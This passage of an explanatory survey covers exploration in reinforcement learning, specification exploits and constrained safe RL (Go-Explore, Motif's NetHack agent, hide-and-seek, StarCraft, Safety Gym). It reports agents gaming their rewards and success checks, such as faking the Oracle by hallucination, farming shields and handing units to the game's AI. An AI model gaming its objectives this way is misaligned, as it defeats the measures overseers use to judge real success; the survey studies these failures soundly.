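| 2016 | Pseudo-counts | 3,700 |
| 2018 | Random network distillation | 8,152 |
| 2019 | Go-Explore | 43,763 |
| 2019 | Go-Explore with game knowledge | 666,474 |
| 2020 | Go-Explore, later version | 43,791 |
| 2020 | Later version with game knowledge | 1,731,645 |

The last score, which Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020) report in *First return, then explore*, is above the human world record of 1.2 million. By then the main obstacle to a higher score was the benchmark's time limit, and without it one agent frequently passed 40 million points. The benchmark score can therefore show little further progress, at least for methods that may save and restore the game. Random network distillation could not do this and faced random disturbances throughout training, so the scores in the table are not directly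 comparable.

A robotics test in the same paper gives better evidence that returning first is what matters. A simulated arm had to put an object on a particular shelf and earned a reward only for succeeding. An agent with a count-based bonus used the same cells as Go-Explore but never earned a reward in a billion frames. Go-Explore found solutions for all four shelves in a fiftieth as many frames.

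The stronger search also found a bug. In the last room of each level, gems worth 1,000 points keep appearing until the game moves the player on. A sequence of actions called the "treasure room curse" lets the player stay there indefinitely. In the 2019 experiments without game knowledge, 57 of 100 runs solved the first level, and in 51 of those the highest-scoring route used the bug. The exploit resembles the CoastRunners lagoon, but here the researchers removed those routes before training the final network.

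### When novelty is not progress

A novelty bonus is itself a specification that an agent can satisfy without exploring anything useful. Many earlier bonuses rewarded errors in predicting the next screen from the current screen and action. These errors shrink with practice when the world is predictable, but an agent cannot learn to predict television static or coin tosses, so if it finds either, it can collect the bonus forever. This is called the noisy-television problem, and according to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), it appeared soon after the first prediction-error bonuses in 1991. The first remedy rewarded the decrease in error instead of the error itself, but Burda and colleagues consider such methods computationally demanding.

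A later remedy measured prediction errors only on features that the agent could affect, but it failed when the agent could cause unpredictable changes itself. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) put a television in a simulated maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents still reached the goal.

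The problem also occurs without a television. To stop agents from memorizing a fixed sequence of actions, researchers often make Atari games repeat the previous action at random. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent rewarded for errors in predicting the next screen ended up moving back and forth between two rooms, because it could not predict whether a step near the boundary would carry it across, and it averaged 400 points. Random network distillation avoids this problem because its predictor has to reproduce a fixed, deterministic function of the current screen.

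A different kind of bonus at first failed in Pokémon Red, a role-playing game in which the player travels between towns. In an account quoted by Dharna and colleagues, the developer, Whidden, describes storing shrunken copies of past screens and rewarding the agent whenever the current screen had no close match. The agent soon learned to leave the starting room, but then it stayed in one part of the first town, where animated water, flowers and passing characters kept combining into new screens. It could earn rewards more easily by standing there than by walking to the next town. Whidden raised the amount by which a screen had to differ to count as new, and the agent began to explore the rest of the map.

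That was an easy fix because anyone watching could see what the agent was looking at. But a coarser test of novelty can hide real differences. Go-Explore's shrunken images hid such differences in Pitfall, where many places look nearly identical but require different actions. With those images, the search reached about 22 rooms and found no points. When the cells recorded the room number and position instead, it reached all 255 rooms.

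A novelty bonus can also attract an agent to danger. Burda and colleagues noticed that once their random network distillation agent had collected all the points it could reliably get, it often kept interacting with hazards. It jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved between laser gates, and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. They suggest that such moments are hard to reach and survive, so they are rare in the agent's experience and keep earning a bonus.

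The bonus itself does not discourage dying. In the curiosity study, which gave agents neither the game's points nor a signal that a game had ended, death was something "to be avoided only if it is boring." The agents did avoid it, because dying sent them back to the familiar start of the game, where they could earn little bonus. This protection came from the design of the games. A robot that damages itself in an unfamiliar way may well produce observations it has never had before, and the bonus would then reward it for the damage.

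### The hallucinated Oracle

NetHack, a dungeon game first released in 1987, generates a new maze with different monsters and items every time. In the Oracle task, an agent earns a reward only when it stands next to the Oracle, a character who lives several levels down. Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*, tried to guide the search with a language model's general knowledge instead of novelty alone. NetHack describes many events in short messages, such as "The door opens." Llama 2, a language model with 70 billion parameters, compared pairs of these messages and chose the one that suggested better play. A smaller network then learned a score r for each message from 500,000 pairs, with the probability of preferring message 1 to message 2 set to

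exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

During training, a message with a score in the top half earned a bonus of r/N³, where N is the number of times the message had appeared in the current rollout. A second appearance was therefore worth an eighth as much as the first. Without this division, agents got stuck in endless loops, seeking objects they had no action for using.

Agents trained only on the novelty bonus earned more points than agents trained on the game's score. They killed the player's pet in about 33% of games, compared with 99% for the score-trained agents.

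When Klissarov and colleagues combined the bonus with the Oracle reward, the agent succeeded about 30% of the time. Dharna and colleagues reported the figure as 40%. Agents using random network distillation or two newer novelty bonuses made no meaningful progress. But the successful agent almost never left the first level. It survived for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mold, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen, which it killed and ate. While a character hallucinates, monsters look like other creatures. The agent approached a monster without attacking it and tried to stay alive until the monster happened to look like the Oracle. The success check used only the appearance of nearby characters, so the agent received the reward.

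This is a clear specification exploit, and neither reward produced it alone. The agent received the Oracle reward too rarely to learn from it, but the message bonus taught it to fight and survive, which the exploit required. Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition." They also found that when they slightly reworded the language model's prompt, the resulting agent went down the dungeon to find the real Oracle. A small difference in how the model rated messages apparently changed which solution the agent found first.

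Earlier searches had not found the exploit, which could have made the task look safe, but their failures showed only that those agents were too weak to reach it. Klissarov and colleagues had also fixed a fault in the game's interface that prevented agents from eating most of the items they carried, which complicates the comparison with previous work. The fix may have made eating easier to learn, but it does not explain how the agent came to combine eating, waiting and holding back from attack.

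The fix required that the agent not be hallucinating when it reached the Oracle. The same method still solved the task under this rule, but less often. The drop gives a rough idea of how much of the original success came from the easier route.

### Collecting different behaviors

The methods so far use novelty to find reward, but Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley's novelty search rewards an agent for behaving in new ways, whether or not the behavior helps with the task. The reasoning is that a poor solution with an unusual property can be a step toward a good one, and an agent that follows only the task reward would discard it. Quality-diversity methods combine novelty search with a measure of performance. MAP-Elites, one of the best known, divides possible behaviors into cells and keeps the best solution it finds in each. Go-Explore's archive is based on the one in MAP-Elites, but its cells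 are places in a game, while MAP-Elites cells usually represent styles of behavior.

In 2024, Batra and colleagues applied a method of this kind to a simulated humanoid, in an experiment that Dharna and colleagues describe. In the benchmark, the humanoid must move forward as fast as possible, and an attempt normally ends if its torso drops too low. Batra and colleagues wanted a varied collection of gaits, which they classified by the share of time each foot touched the ground. They assumed that no gait could keep both feet off the ground the whole time. When they removed the height limit to see what would happen, the humanoid dropped to the ground and pushed itself along with its hips, holding its torso and hands in the air. Its feet almost never touched the ground. MAP-Elites had earlier found a similar solution for a six-legged robot, which flipped onto its back and moved without using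 its feet.

Dharna and colleagues list the hip gait among exploits of weak environments, since the fall limit had implicitly required the humanoid to walk upright. But the limit was also there to save computing time and make learning more stable, and Batra and colleagues removed it on purpose. They wanted movement at every level of foot contact, and the hip gait reached a level they had thought impossible. They report no error in the simulated physics. The gait was a valid solution for their purpose and a novel strategy by the definition used here. The same movement would be an exploit if an engineer had removed the limit while trying to build a robot that walks, though it might become useful again if the robot's feet were damaged.

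An archive makes this ambiguity less of a problem. Training a single policy for speed would keep only the hip gait if that were fastest, but an archive also stores gaits that use the feet, so a person can choose among them later. Ecoffet and colleagues made such a choice when they discarded the treasure-room routes and trained on the best remaining ones. They could do so because they recognized the bug, which already had a name. If they hadn't, keeping the highest-scoring route would have selected the exploit in 51 of the 57 successful runs.

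## Hide-and-seek: tool use and physics exploits from the same training run

An improving opponent can keep an agent searching, as a novelty bonus can, because a strategy that wins now may stop winning later. AlphaGo Zero learned through self-play in a game whose rules determine every legal move. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) used self-play in a simulated physical world, where it is much harder to foresee everything an agent might do.

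The agents played hide-and-seek in a square arena with randomly placed walls and rooms, three to nine movable boxes and two ramps. Each team had one to three members. An agent could move, turn, grab an object in front of it and lock an object in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it. A game lasted 240 time steps. For the first 96, the seekers could not move and nobody scored. After that, each hider earned +1 per step if all the hiders were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, while the seekers earned the opposite. Agents also lost 10 points for going too far outside the 18-meter play area. They received no direct reward for using boxes or ramps.

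OpenAI trained the agents at large scale, using a standard policy gradient method with a small entropy bonus and no novelty bonus. The agents needed 132.3 million games, or 31.7 billion time steps, to learn the fourth of the six strategies below, which took 34 hours on OpenAI's distributed system. They never learned it with batches a quarter of the usual size or smaller. *Replication of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem* (2023) reports that shelters appeared 22.7 million steps sooner with batches about a twentieth of the size. However, its version of the game ended when a seeker touched a hider, so the two results are hard to compare.

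### Six strategies in turn

The table shows roughly how many games had been played when each strategy appeared. The last figure comes from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*. The others come from Baker and colleagues, whose rounded count for the fourth strategy is somewhat lower than the 132.3 million above.

| Strategy | Team | Games played |
|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | both | early in training |
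| Building shelters | hiders | 25 million |
| Using ramps | seekers | 100 million |
| Locking ramps | hiders | 110 million |
| Riding on boxes | seekers | 380 million |
| Locking all the boxes | hiders | 458 million |

Hiders built shelters by pushing boxes together or against walls and locking them. Seekers then learned to drag a ramp to the shelter and jump in, so hiders began moving the ramps to the edge of the arena and locking them there before building. Much later, seekers started bringing an unlocked box to a locked ramp, climbing the ramp, stepping onto the box and riding it to the shelter. Hiders finally learned to lock every box first, but their average reward kept falling, probably because teams of one or two often ran out of time to do so.

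The agents learned to use tools without any reward for doing so because each team's success changed how the other could earn reward. While the shelters held, seekers scored close to −1 per step whatever they did. When a seeker happened to get in using a ramp, that rollout scored far above average, so the update made its actions more likely. Once seekers used ramps regularly, a shelter alone no longer protected the hiders, who could now score higher by moving the ramps away. Researchers call this process an autocurriculum, in which competing agents keep creating new tasks for each other.

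Variety in the arena also helped. When Baker and colleagues removed the walls, only four strategies appeared, and only two appeared when they also limited each team to one agent. Novelty bonuses did not produce comparable behavior. An agent rewarded for reaching rarely visited states moved boxes around when the visit counts covered only the boxes' positions, but moved them much less when the counts covered everything it could observe. A person had to choose which features to count for the bonus to produce useful behavior.

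The researchers had expected the locked ramps to be the last strategy, and Quanta Magazine reports that they suspected the program would produce nothing new. Box riding appeared after another 270 million games, more than twice as many as the first four strategies had taken together. If the researchers had stopped at 150 million games and inspected the agents, they would have found no sign of it.

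### Running away and removing the ramps

The agents also found strategies that the designers rejected. In early versions, the arena had no boundary. Dharna and colleagues describe hiders using their head start to grab a wall, then backing away from the seekers forever while holding it in front of them. Packt Hub, a technology news site, describes endless running with a box as a rare outcome when agents are not penalized for leaving. The designers changed the environment by putting walls around the arena, and changed the reward by penalizing agents for going too far outside.

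Such a penalty works only if it outweighs the gain from running away. Being hidden instead of seen earns 2 more points per step, so a 10-point penalty for every step outside would make running away a bad choice. A single 10-point penalty per game would be too small, because staying hidden for all 144 scored steps earns 288 points more than being seen throughout.

Both teams also learned to exploit the walls. Hiders pushed a ramp into a corner at an angle that made the physics engine, MuJoCo, let it pass through the wall and out of the seekers' reach. Seekers ran at a wall with a ramp at the right angle and launched themselves upward. Baker and colleagues describe no fix for either behavior in the main arena. In a simpler version with one fixed room, they penalized both teams for taking objects outside, which would discourage hiders from pushing ramps out. Correcting the contact physics would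 change the environment instead of the reward and make the trick impossible.

### Why box riding is hard to classify

In this simulation, an agent moves by applying a force to itself, whether or not it is touching the ground. If the agent grabs a box while standing on it, the same force moves both. A person standing on a crate cannot drag it this way, because pulling on the crate also pulls the person in the opposite direction.

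Baker and colleagues counted box riding as the fifth stage of the agents' progress, but also listed it among "unwanted behaviors" that exploit small inaccuracies in the environment. Baker told Quanta Magazine that box riding was unexpected but exciting. Dharna and colleagues call it a bug and write that the designers wanted strategies like those a human player might try. Whether box riding is a novel strategy or a specification exploit therefore depends on whether the designers accept this use of the physics.

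The training process did not distinguish tool use from exploits. The same reward and algorithm that had produced shelters and ramp use also produced the exploits, and a seeker earned +1 for seeing a hider however it had reached the shelter. Physical realism does not separate the two either, since freezing a box so that no opponent can move it is also physically odd, yet the designers deliberately gave agents that ability. Hiders kept ramps from the seekers both by locking them at the edge of the arena, which counted as progress, and by pushing them through the edge, which counted as an exploit.

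A real robot could in principle push a ramp against a wall and climb it, but it could not ride a box by applying a force that exists only in the simulator. If the designers allowed agents to push themselves only while touching the ground, they could still use ramps, but box riding would stop working.

Box riding barely showed in the training statistics. Reward is hard to interpret when one team's gain is the other's loss, so the researchers also tracked how far agents moved objects and how many they locked. Shelter building changed these numbers a lot, but box riding only slightly increased box movement after the preparation phase, so someone had to watch the games to see what the seekers were doing.

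In another version of the game, seekers earned points for collecting food, and hiders lost the same number. Baker and colleagues expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food. Instead, the hiders pushed the motionless seekers into a corner during the preparation phase and trapped them there with boxes. The designers welcomed this behavior, though many players would call it cheating.

This version also penalized hiders for going near the walls after the preparation phase, to keep them close to the food. The trapping strategy appeared after about 70 billion time steps. It took half as long without the penalty and twice as long when the penalty applied for the whole game, but the hiders learned it every time. Under the strictest penalty, they stayed near the center and used a long box to push the seekers away. The penalty was not meant to prevent trapping, but the result shows that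 penalizing one part of a strategy can delay the strategy and change its form without eliminating it.

### Testing what the agents had learned

Baker and colleagues then tested whether the skills carried over to five new tasks. They compared agents pretrained on hide-and-seek with agents pretrained with a count-based novelty bonus and agents that started from random weights.

| New task | Result for the hide-and-seek agents |
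|---|---|
| Lock a hidden box and return to the start | slightly better than both |
| Work out the order in which to lock four boxes | slightly better than both |
| Place boxes on marked sites | slightly better than both |
| Count boxes that have moved out of sight | slightly worse than the novelty-trained agents |
| Build a shelter around a cylinder | same final score as the random start, but slightly slower to learn |

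The shelter result is the most surprising, because these agents had built shelters in hundreds of millions of games. Baker and colleagues suspect that the agents' skills were too entangled with the original game to adapt easily. Agents from the first stage of training, before any tool use, did about as well on the two construction tasks as agents from later stages. Memory did seem to improve, since sixth-stage agents scored 20% higher than first-stage agents at locking a box and returning.

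OpenAI concedes in its account of the work that the agents could not apply their building skill in other contexts, even after a little retraining. The tests are therefore weak evidence that a policy that uses tools well in one arena has learned a general ability to use them. Wojciech Jaśkowski, a computer scientist outside the project, told Quanta Magazine that he saw no groundbreaking methods in it and doubted its usefulness.

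### StarCraft: regenerating shields and borrowed skill

Two exploits in another multi-agent benchmark show more clearly how a flawed reward differs from a flawed environment. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) introduced 14 small battles based on the strategy game StarCraft II. A separate agent controls each unit on one side, and the game's built-in program controls the enemy. The goal is to win as many battles as possible, but the default reward also counts damage and kills, so that agents have something to learn from before they can win. According to *SMAClite* (2023), which presents a lightweight version of the benchmark, the team earns one point for each point of damage, 10 for each kill and 200 for winning, before scaling.

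Some enemy units have shields that grow back when nobody attacks them. In an account that Dharna and colleagues collected, Samvelyan describes agents that let these units live, waited for their shields to recover and shot them away again. A team that keeps one last enemy alive gives up the 200 points for winning, the 10 for the kill and the points for the enemy's remaining health. It scores more than it would by winning once it has removed more than that total in regrown shields.

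*Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zawalski, Michalewski and colleagues, 2021) recorded this exploit taking over during training. The agents controlled three Stalkers, which shoot from a distance, against five Zealots, which fight at close range. After a short period of training, the agents won almost every battle. Then their average return rose quickly while their win rate fell and became unstable. Their final median win rate was 0%, compared with 100% for two other algorithms. Unlike the hide-and-seek team, these researchers could detect the problem because they had win rate as a separate measure of success.

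The same algorithm found a legitimate strategy in another battle, where six Zealots face 24 smaller enemies called Zerglings. The benchmark's designers expected the Zealots to defend a narrow passage. Instead, one or two Zealots drew most of the Zerglings to the other side of the map and died there, while the rest hid in a corner and later attacked from behind. The algorithm won a median of 91% of these battles. Zawalski and colleagues found that strong exploration early in training was crucial to good results, and they used a large initial entropy bonus throughout the benchmark, including in the battle where the algorithm learned shield farming.

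The second exploit appeared in early experiments without the shaped reward. Jakob Foerster, another of the benchmark's creators, told Dharna and colleagues that rewards were rising and training seemed to be going well. When the researchers watched the battles, they saw that the agents had learned to run out of the simulator's "field of control." This handed their units to StarCraft's built-in program, which fought well. If the reward counted only wins and losses, the researchers could not have detected this exploit from the win rate, because the team was winning.

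The designers fixed this by changing the environment so that the built-in program could no longer take over. Dharna and colleagues point out that the designers could instead have changed the reward to penalize agents whenever the program took over. Samvelyan and colleagues also turned off StarCraft's automatic counterattacks by idle units, so that agents would have to learn tactics themselves.

The shield exploit proved harder to remove. Dharna and colleagues write that the designers patched it but do not explain how, and Zawalski and colleagues still encountered it in 2021. *SMAClite* likewise notes that regenerating health and shields can push the total reward above its intended maximum of 20. The benchmark also offers a reward of +1 for winning and −1 for losing, which makes shield farming worthless, but Zawalski and colleagues consider it too hard to learn from in most of the battles.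 Turning off regeneration would keep the reward that is easier to learn from but change the game. Rewarding only damage that brings an enemy below its lowest combined health and shields so far might avoid both problems, because shooting away a regrown shield would earn nothing.

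## Safety Gym: exploring under a limit on unsafe events

Unsafe exploration did no damage in the games and simulations described so far, but it could injure someone if a robot learned in a factory or a car learned on a public road. In 2019, OpenAI released Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks for measuring this danger. Each task has a reward for completing it and a separate signal, called the cost, that counts unsafe events. The agent should earn as much reward as possible while keeping its average cost below a limit. OpenAI's announcement, *Safety Gym* (2019), gives the example of a self-driving car that can learn to avoid accidents without experiencing them. The methods researchers first tested on these tasks do not achieve this, because they learn about a danger by encountering it.

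### A limit instead of a fixed penalty

The usual mathematical framework is the constrained Markov decision process, which adds a cost function and a limit d to the ordinary reinforcement learning problem:

maximize J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

Here J_r(π) is the expected return of policy π, and J_c(π) is the expected total cost of a rollout. Designers can also use several costs, each with its own limit.

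A simpler approach would subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for every unsafe event, but the right size of penalty is hard to find. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, tried this with a simulated four-legged robot that earned reward for running in a wide circle but was supposed to stay inside a narrower safe area. With a penalty weight of 1, the robot was outside the safe area very often. With a weight of 5, it rarely left the area but never learned to earn any reward. Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019), in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which introduced Safety Gym, point out that a designer cannot work out the right weight from a safety requirement before training. A limit lets the designer state the requirement directly and leaves the algorithm to find the weight.

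The limit applies to the average cost, so with d = 25, a policy could have a cost of 100 in one of every four rollouts and no cost in the others. Designers who find this unacceptable can instead limit the probability of a high total cost, the average of the worst outcomes, or the expected cost in each state. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reviews seven common formulations. It also describes the growing use of constraints in language models, where developers want to prevent harmful text without making the model less helpful.

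### The Lagrangian method

The Lagrangian method turns the limit into a penalty whose weight changes during training. This weight is called the multiplier, λ, and the agent maximizes

J_r(π) − λ · (J_c(π) − d)

Training repeats three steps. The agent runs a batch of rollouts with its current policy, and the training process measures their average cost. An ordinary update, such as a policy gradient, then improves the policy, using the reward minus λ times the cost in place of the reward alone. Finally, the training process adjusts the multiplier:

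λ ← max(0, λ + α · (J_c − d))

Here α is a step size. The multiplier rises when the measured cost is above the limit and falls when the cost is below it, but never goes below zero.

Suppose the limit is 25, α is 0.01 and the multiplier λ starts at zero. The agent has found a shortcut through a dangerous area that earns 5 extra reward and adds 10 to the cost, so the shortcut's net value is 5 − 10λ. The table shows λ over five batches with hypothetical costs.

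| Average cost of the batch | Multiplier afterwards | Net value of the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | 0 | 5 |
| 60 | 0.35 | 1.5 |
| 60 | 0.70 | −2 |
| 15 | 0.60 | −1 |
| 15 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 15 | 0.40 | 1 |

After the first batch, the multiplier rises by 0.01 × (60 − 25) = 0.35, but the agent still does better by taking the shortcut. That changes only after a second batch with the same high cost. The agent therefore learns the limit by exceeding it. If its cost had never exceeded 25, the multiplier would have stayed at zero, and the update would not have discouraged the shortcut.

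The effect is also temporary. Once the agent behaves safely, the multiplier falls, and after three batches at a cost of 15 the shortcut is worth taking again. The cost can swing above and below the limit for some time before it settles. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019) notes that the method ensures safety once the policy has converged, but doesn't guarantee it for the policies the agent uses before then. In *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty*, Yang, Wang and colleagues propose a penalty that starts before the agent reaches the limit.

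Starting with a high multiplier does not solve the problem. Achiam and colleagues set it to 1,000 in two simple tasks, which kept the agents within the limit but could greatly reduce their reward. They add that this protection may not last, because after the multiplier falls, the agent can learn a new behavior that requires a much higher one. The four-legged robot learned such a behavior when its multiplier started at zero. It stayed roughly within its limit for about 350 updates, until it learned to run and its unsafe events increased faster than the multiplier.

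### Constrained policy optimization

Achiam and colleagues proposed an alternative, constrained policy optimization (CPO), which calculates a new multiplier from scratch at every update. From a batch of rollouts, it estimates how a small change Δθ in the policy's parameters would affect reward and cost. It then solves

maximize g · Δθ subject to c + b · Δθ ≤ 0 and ½ Δθᵀ H Δθ ≤ δ

Here g is the gradient of the reward, b is the gradient of the cost, and c is the current cost minus the limit. The matrix H measures how strongly a change in the parameters alters the policy's action probabilities, and δ caps how much they can change. CPO looks for the small parameter change that gives the largest predicted gain in reward while keeping the predicted cost within the limit.

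If the current cost is 20 and the limit is 25, for example, the change may add up to 5 to the predicted cost. If the cost is 60, the change must reduce it by at least 35. When no change within the allowed size can do that, CPO ignores the reward and takes the step that reduces the cost fastest. In either case, it checks the proposed change against the collected rollouts and shrinks it if the estimates were too optimistic.

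Achiam and colleagues proved a bound on how far one exact update can overshoot:

J_c(new policy) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)²

Here γ is the discount factor, which makes later costs count less, and ε is the largest amount, in any state, by which the new policy's choice of action changes the expected cost. The bound can be so loose that it rules nothing out. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, it allows an overshoot of 140, but the discounted total can never exceed 100 if the cost per step is at most 1.

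CPO did much better in experiments than this bound suggests. In the simpler tasks, it held the cost almost exactly at the limit, while a Lagrangian method often exceeded the limit during training. In most tasks, Achiam and colleagues created a safety margin by adding the predicted probability of soon entering an unsafe state to the cost. This margin almost completely offset the errors from CPO's approximations.

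### What the Safety Gym study found

Safety Gym has three robots. Point can turn and move forward or backward, Car has two separately driven wheels, and Doggo walks on four legs. Each robot can be given one of three tasks: reaching a series of positions, pressing whichever button is highlighted, or pushing a box to a series of positions. The dangers include marked areas on the ground, fragile vases, fixed pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects called gremlins. Each of the nine combinations of robot and task has an easier and a harder version with dangers, which makes 18 environments. Each combination also has a version without dangers for testing ordinary learning. The layout changes in every rollout, so an agent cannot succeed by memorizing a route.

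A rollout lasts 1,000 steps. Ray and colleagues set a limit of 25 steps with an unsafe interaction per rollout, so a robot could spend 2.5% of its time doing something unsafe. They trained Point and Car for 10 million steps, or 10,000 rollouts. Even a training run that averaged exactly 25 unsafe steps per rollout would therefore contain 250,000 of them.

The Safety Gym experiments compared two standard policy-gradient algorithms that ignored unsafe events, PPO and TRPO, with Lagrangian versions of both and with CPO. The table gives averages over the 18 environments, with three runs in each, as percentages of PPO's result.

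| Algorithm | Final reward | Final cost above the limit | Cost over all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| TRPO | 109% | 113% | 100% |
| PPO with Lagrangian method | 24% | 3% | 25% |
| TRPO with Lagrangian method | 33% | 2% | 27% |
| CPO | 78% | 59% | 65% |

The Lagrangian versions nearly eliminated the final excess over the limit and cut the cost accumulated in training by about three-quarters. CPO kept far more of the reward but exceeded the limit in almost every environment. Under the study's comparison rule, any agent that breaks the limit ranks below every agent that meets it, so CPO's extra reward did not count in its favor.

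This contradicted the 2017 result, which Achiam had also worked on. Ray and colleagues attribute CPO's failure to approximation errors and infer that their environments are harder than the earlier ones. They left out the learned safety margin that had helped CPO in 2017, so the comparison does not show how well the complete method would have done. They tuned all the algorithms by hand and caution that better settings might improve the results.

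The remaining quarter of the unsafe events during training are harder to prevent. Ray and colleagues conclude that standard algorithms that neither store past experience nor learn a model of the world "must continually experience unsafe events in order to learn about them." An agent that no longer encounters a danger collects no new information about it. Other researchers have tried to prevent every unsafe action during training, for instance by having a person block dangerous ones.

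### Newer benchmarks and methods

Safety Gym depended on a software package that stopped receiving updates after 2021. In *Safety-Gymnasium*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) rebuilt Safety Gym without that package and added new robots, tasks with camera input, and tasks for several agents. They also tested 16 algorithms in 54 environments. In some tasks, a robot earns more reward by moving faster but is subject to a speed limit. The benchmark *GUARD* (2023) also builds on Safety Gym.

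Several newer algorithms try to improve safety during training as well as at the end. Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2024), in *Embedding Safety into RL*, change how the algorithm measures the distance between policies, so that it looks for the next policy only among safe ones. *SB-TRPO* (2025) addresses tasks that require a hard constraint. Every update aims to reduce violations locally, and also improves the reward when the two goals are compatible.

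Early in training, an agent does not yet know where the limits are, so Mattick, Seuß and Mutschler (2026), in *SafeMPO*, make the policy a little safer at each update instead of forcing it to meet the limit at once. The algorithm first solves a simplified problem whose solution is guaranteed to move closer to the safe set, and then trains the neural network to imitate that solution. They prove that methods of this kind converge to the safe set, though violations can still occur before convergence. They also report that even the simplest version matched or beat carefully tuned alternatives and trained more stably early on.

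COX-Q, introduced in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026), deals more directly with exploration. It is designed for agents that reuse stored experience and so need fewer trials. Such an agent can explore by making several estimates of future reward and shifting its action toward what looks best when those estimates are interpreted optimistically. This leads it to try actions that might be very good but can also be dangerous.

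COX-Q first chooses the direction of the shift. Where the predicted cost is within the limit, only the reward matters. Where the predicted cost is too high, the algorithm removes any part of the shift that would raise the cost or lower the reward. It then chooses the size of the shift. If the shift would raise the cost and the agent is still within its limit, the largest permitted size is

min(η, (d − Q_c) / s)

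Here η is the normal maximum shift, Q_c is the predicted future cost, and s is the rate at which that cost rises along the chosen direction. With a limit of 10, a predicted cost of 6 and a rate of 2, the agent may shift its action by at most 2 units, even if η is 6. If the predicted cost is already above the limit and the shift would raise it further, the agent follows its ordinary policy. In most tasks, the algorithm also reduces η when recent costs have been too high.

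Li and colleagues tested this in simulated traffic, where a car had to overtake on a highway, cross an intersection and turn at a T-junction. The car received a penalty of 10 for a collision, leaving the road or a serious traffic violation. Each method trained once in each scenario, then completed 2,000 test rollouts in that scenario. The table gives each method's totals across the three scenarios. Unsafe events in training are collisions and departures from the road, excluding those in a short initial period.

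| Method | Unsafe events in training | Collisions in 6,000 tests | Tests that ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPPOPID: Lagrangian method, new rollouts only | 14,179 | 709 | 0 |
| SACLag: Lagrangian method with stored experience | 5,290 | 282 | 2 |
| CAL: cautious cost estimates | 3,958 | 245 | 19 |
| ORAC: optimistic exploration without a limit on training cost | 10,641 | 143 | 985 |
| COX-Q | 4,582 | 132 | 5 |

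COX-Q had less than half as many unsafe events in training as ORAC. In tests, ORAC collided about as rarely as COX-Q but often failed to finish. CAL was safer than COX-Q during training in all three scenarios, but its final policies had nearly twice as many collisions. With only one training run per scenario, small differences between methods may be due to chance.

None of these numbers would be acceptable on a real road. The cost limit was 0.01 per rollout, or one unsafe event in 1,000 drives, but COX-Q collided in 2.2% of tests. Three-quarters of those collisions happened during overtaking, where the simulator lets other cars change lanes instantly and without signaling.

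COX-Q also depends on accurate cost predictions. It kept training costs close to the cost limit in speed-limit tasks, where speeding produces an immediate cost. In navigation tasks derived from Safety Gym, unsafe events were rarer, and the agent underestimated their cost early in training and exceeded the cost limit. The new exploration rule made little difference in these tasks. Li and colleagues conclude that when costs are rare, underestimating them is a bigger problem than how the agent explores.

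### Dangers that the cost leaves out, and costs that agents exploit

A limit on unsafe events covers only the events that the cost function counts. The easier position-reaching tasks in Safety Gym contain a vase, but hitting it adds no cost. A robot could hit the vase in every rollout and still record zero cost.

A limit on unsafe events would not have prevented most of the exploits in the earlier sections, for the same reason. A cost for collisions might have stopped the CoastRunners boat from ramming other boats, but not from circling in the lagoon. To stop the NetHack agent from hallucinating the Oracle, someone would have had to list that trick as a violation before training, but the designers had not foreseen it. Cost limits can therefore help prevent unsafe exploration when people already know the dangers, but they offer little protection against unexpected specification exploits.

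Agents can also exploit the cost itself. In the driving tasks, Li and colleagues first tried a higher cost for collisions than for lesser violations, as many driving studies do. The car then drove off the road to incur the smaller cost. A sensible driver might do this in an emergency, but the car did it instead of learning to avoid collisions. Li and colleagues then set equal costs for all unsafe events, which removed that incentive. However, equal costs also gave the car no reason to choose a harmless trip onto the grass over a crash, a distinction that would matter on a real road.

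Safety Gym also uses equal costs, so brushing against a vase for one step counts as much as touching a gremlin. Ray and colleagues put all the dangers under one limit. An agent that maximizes reward therefore has a reason to use its whole allowance of 25 on the violations that bring the most reward, even if others would be less harmful. In the 2017 experiments, CPO likewise pushed the cost up to the limit.

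Ray and colleagues respond to the criticism that constraints only shift the problem of specifying what people want, from designing the reward to designing the cost. They argue that an algorithm can learn a cost function from human judgments, as it can learn a reward function. They also expect costs to transfer between tasks better than rewards do. A reward for assembling one product may be useless for another, but a cost for striking a person applies to both. Both conjectures are reasonable, but the Safety Gym experiments used hand-written costs and did not test them.

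### How much freedom a limit leaves

The best argument for a cost limit is that it leaves the agent free to try new behavior wherever the cost is low. A penalty for departing from human play would have discouraged AlphaGo's Move 37, but a cost for unsafe events would not have, because it would be zero for any legal move. COX-Q applies this principle during training by letting only the reward guide exploration as long as the predicted cost is within the limit.

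Li and colleagues provide some indirect support for the claim that a limit preserves novelty. They tried basing the cost on warning signs, such as the time left before a possible collision. The car learned faster at first but ended up with a worse policy than when the cost counted only actual unsafe events. They suggest that the warning signs built in assumptions about how to drive safely and so restricted the search. But neither they nor Ray and colleagues measured how many different strategies their agents found, so the claim remains largely untested.

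The loss of reward in Safety Gym suggests that the freedom is smaller in practice than in theory. The next table compares TRPO's reward with and without the Lagrangian method, again as a percentage of PPO's.

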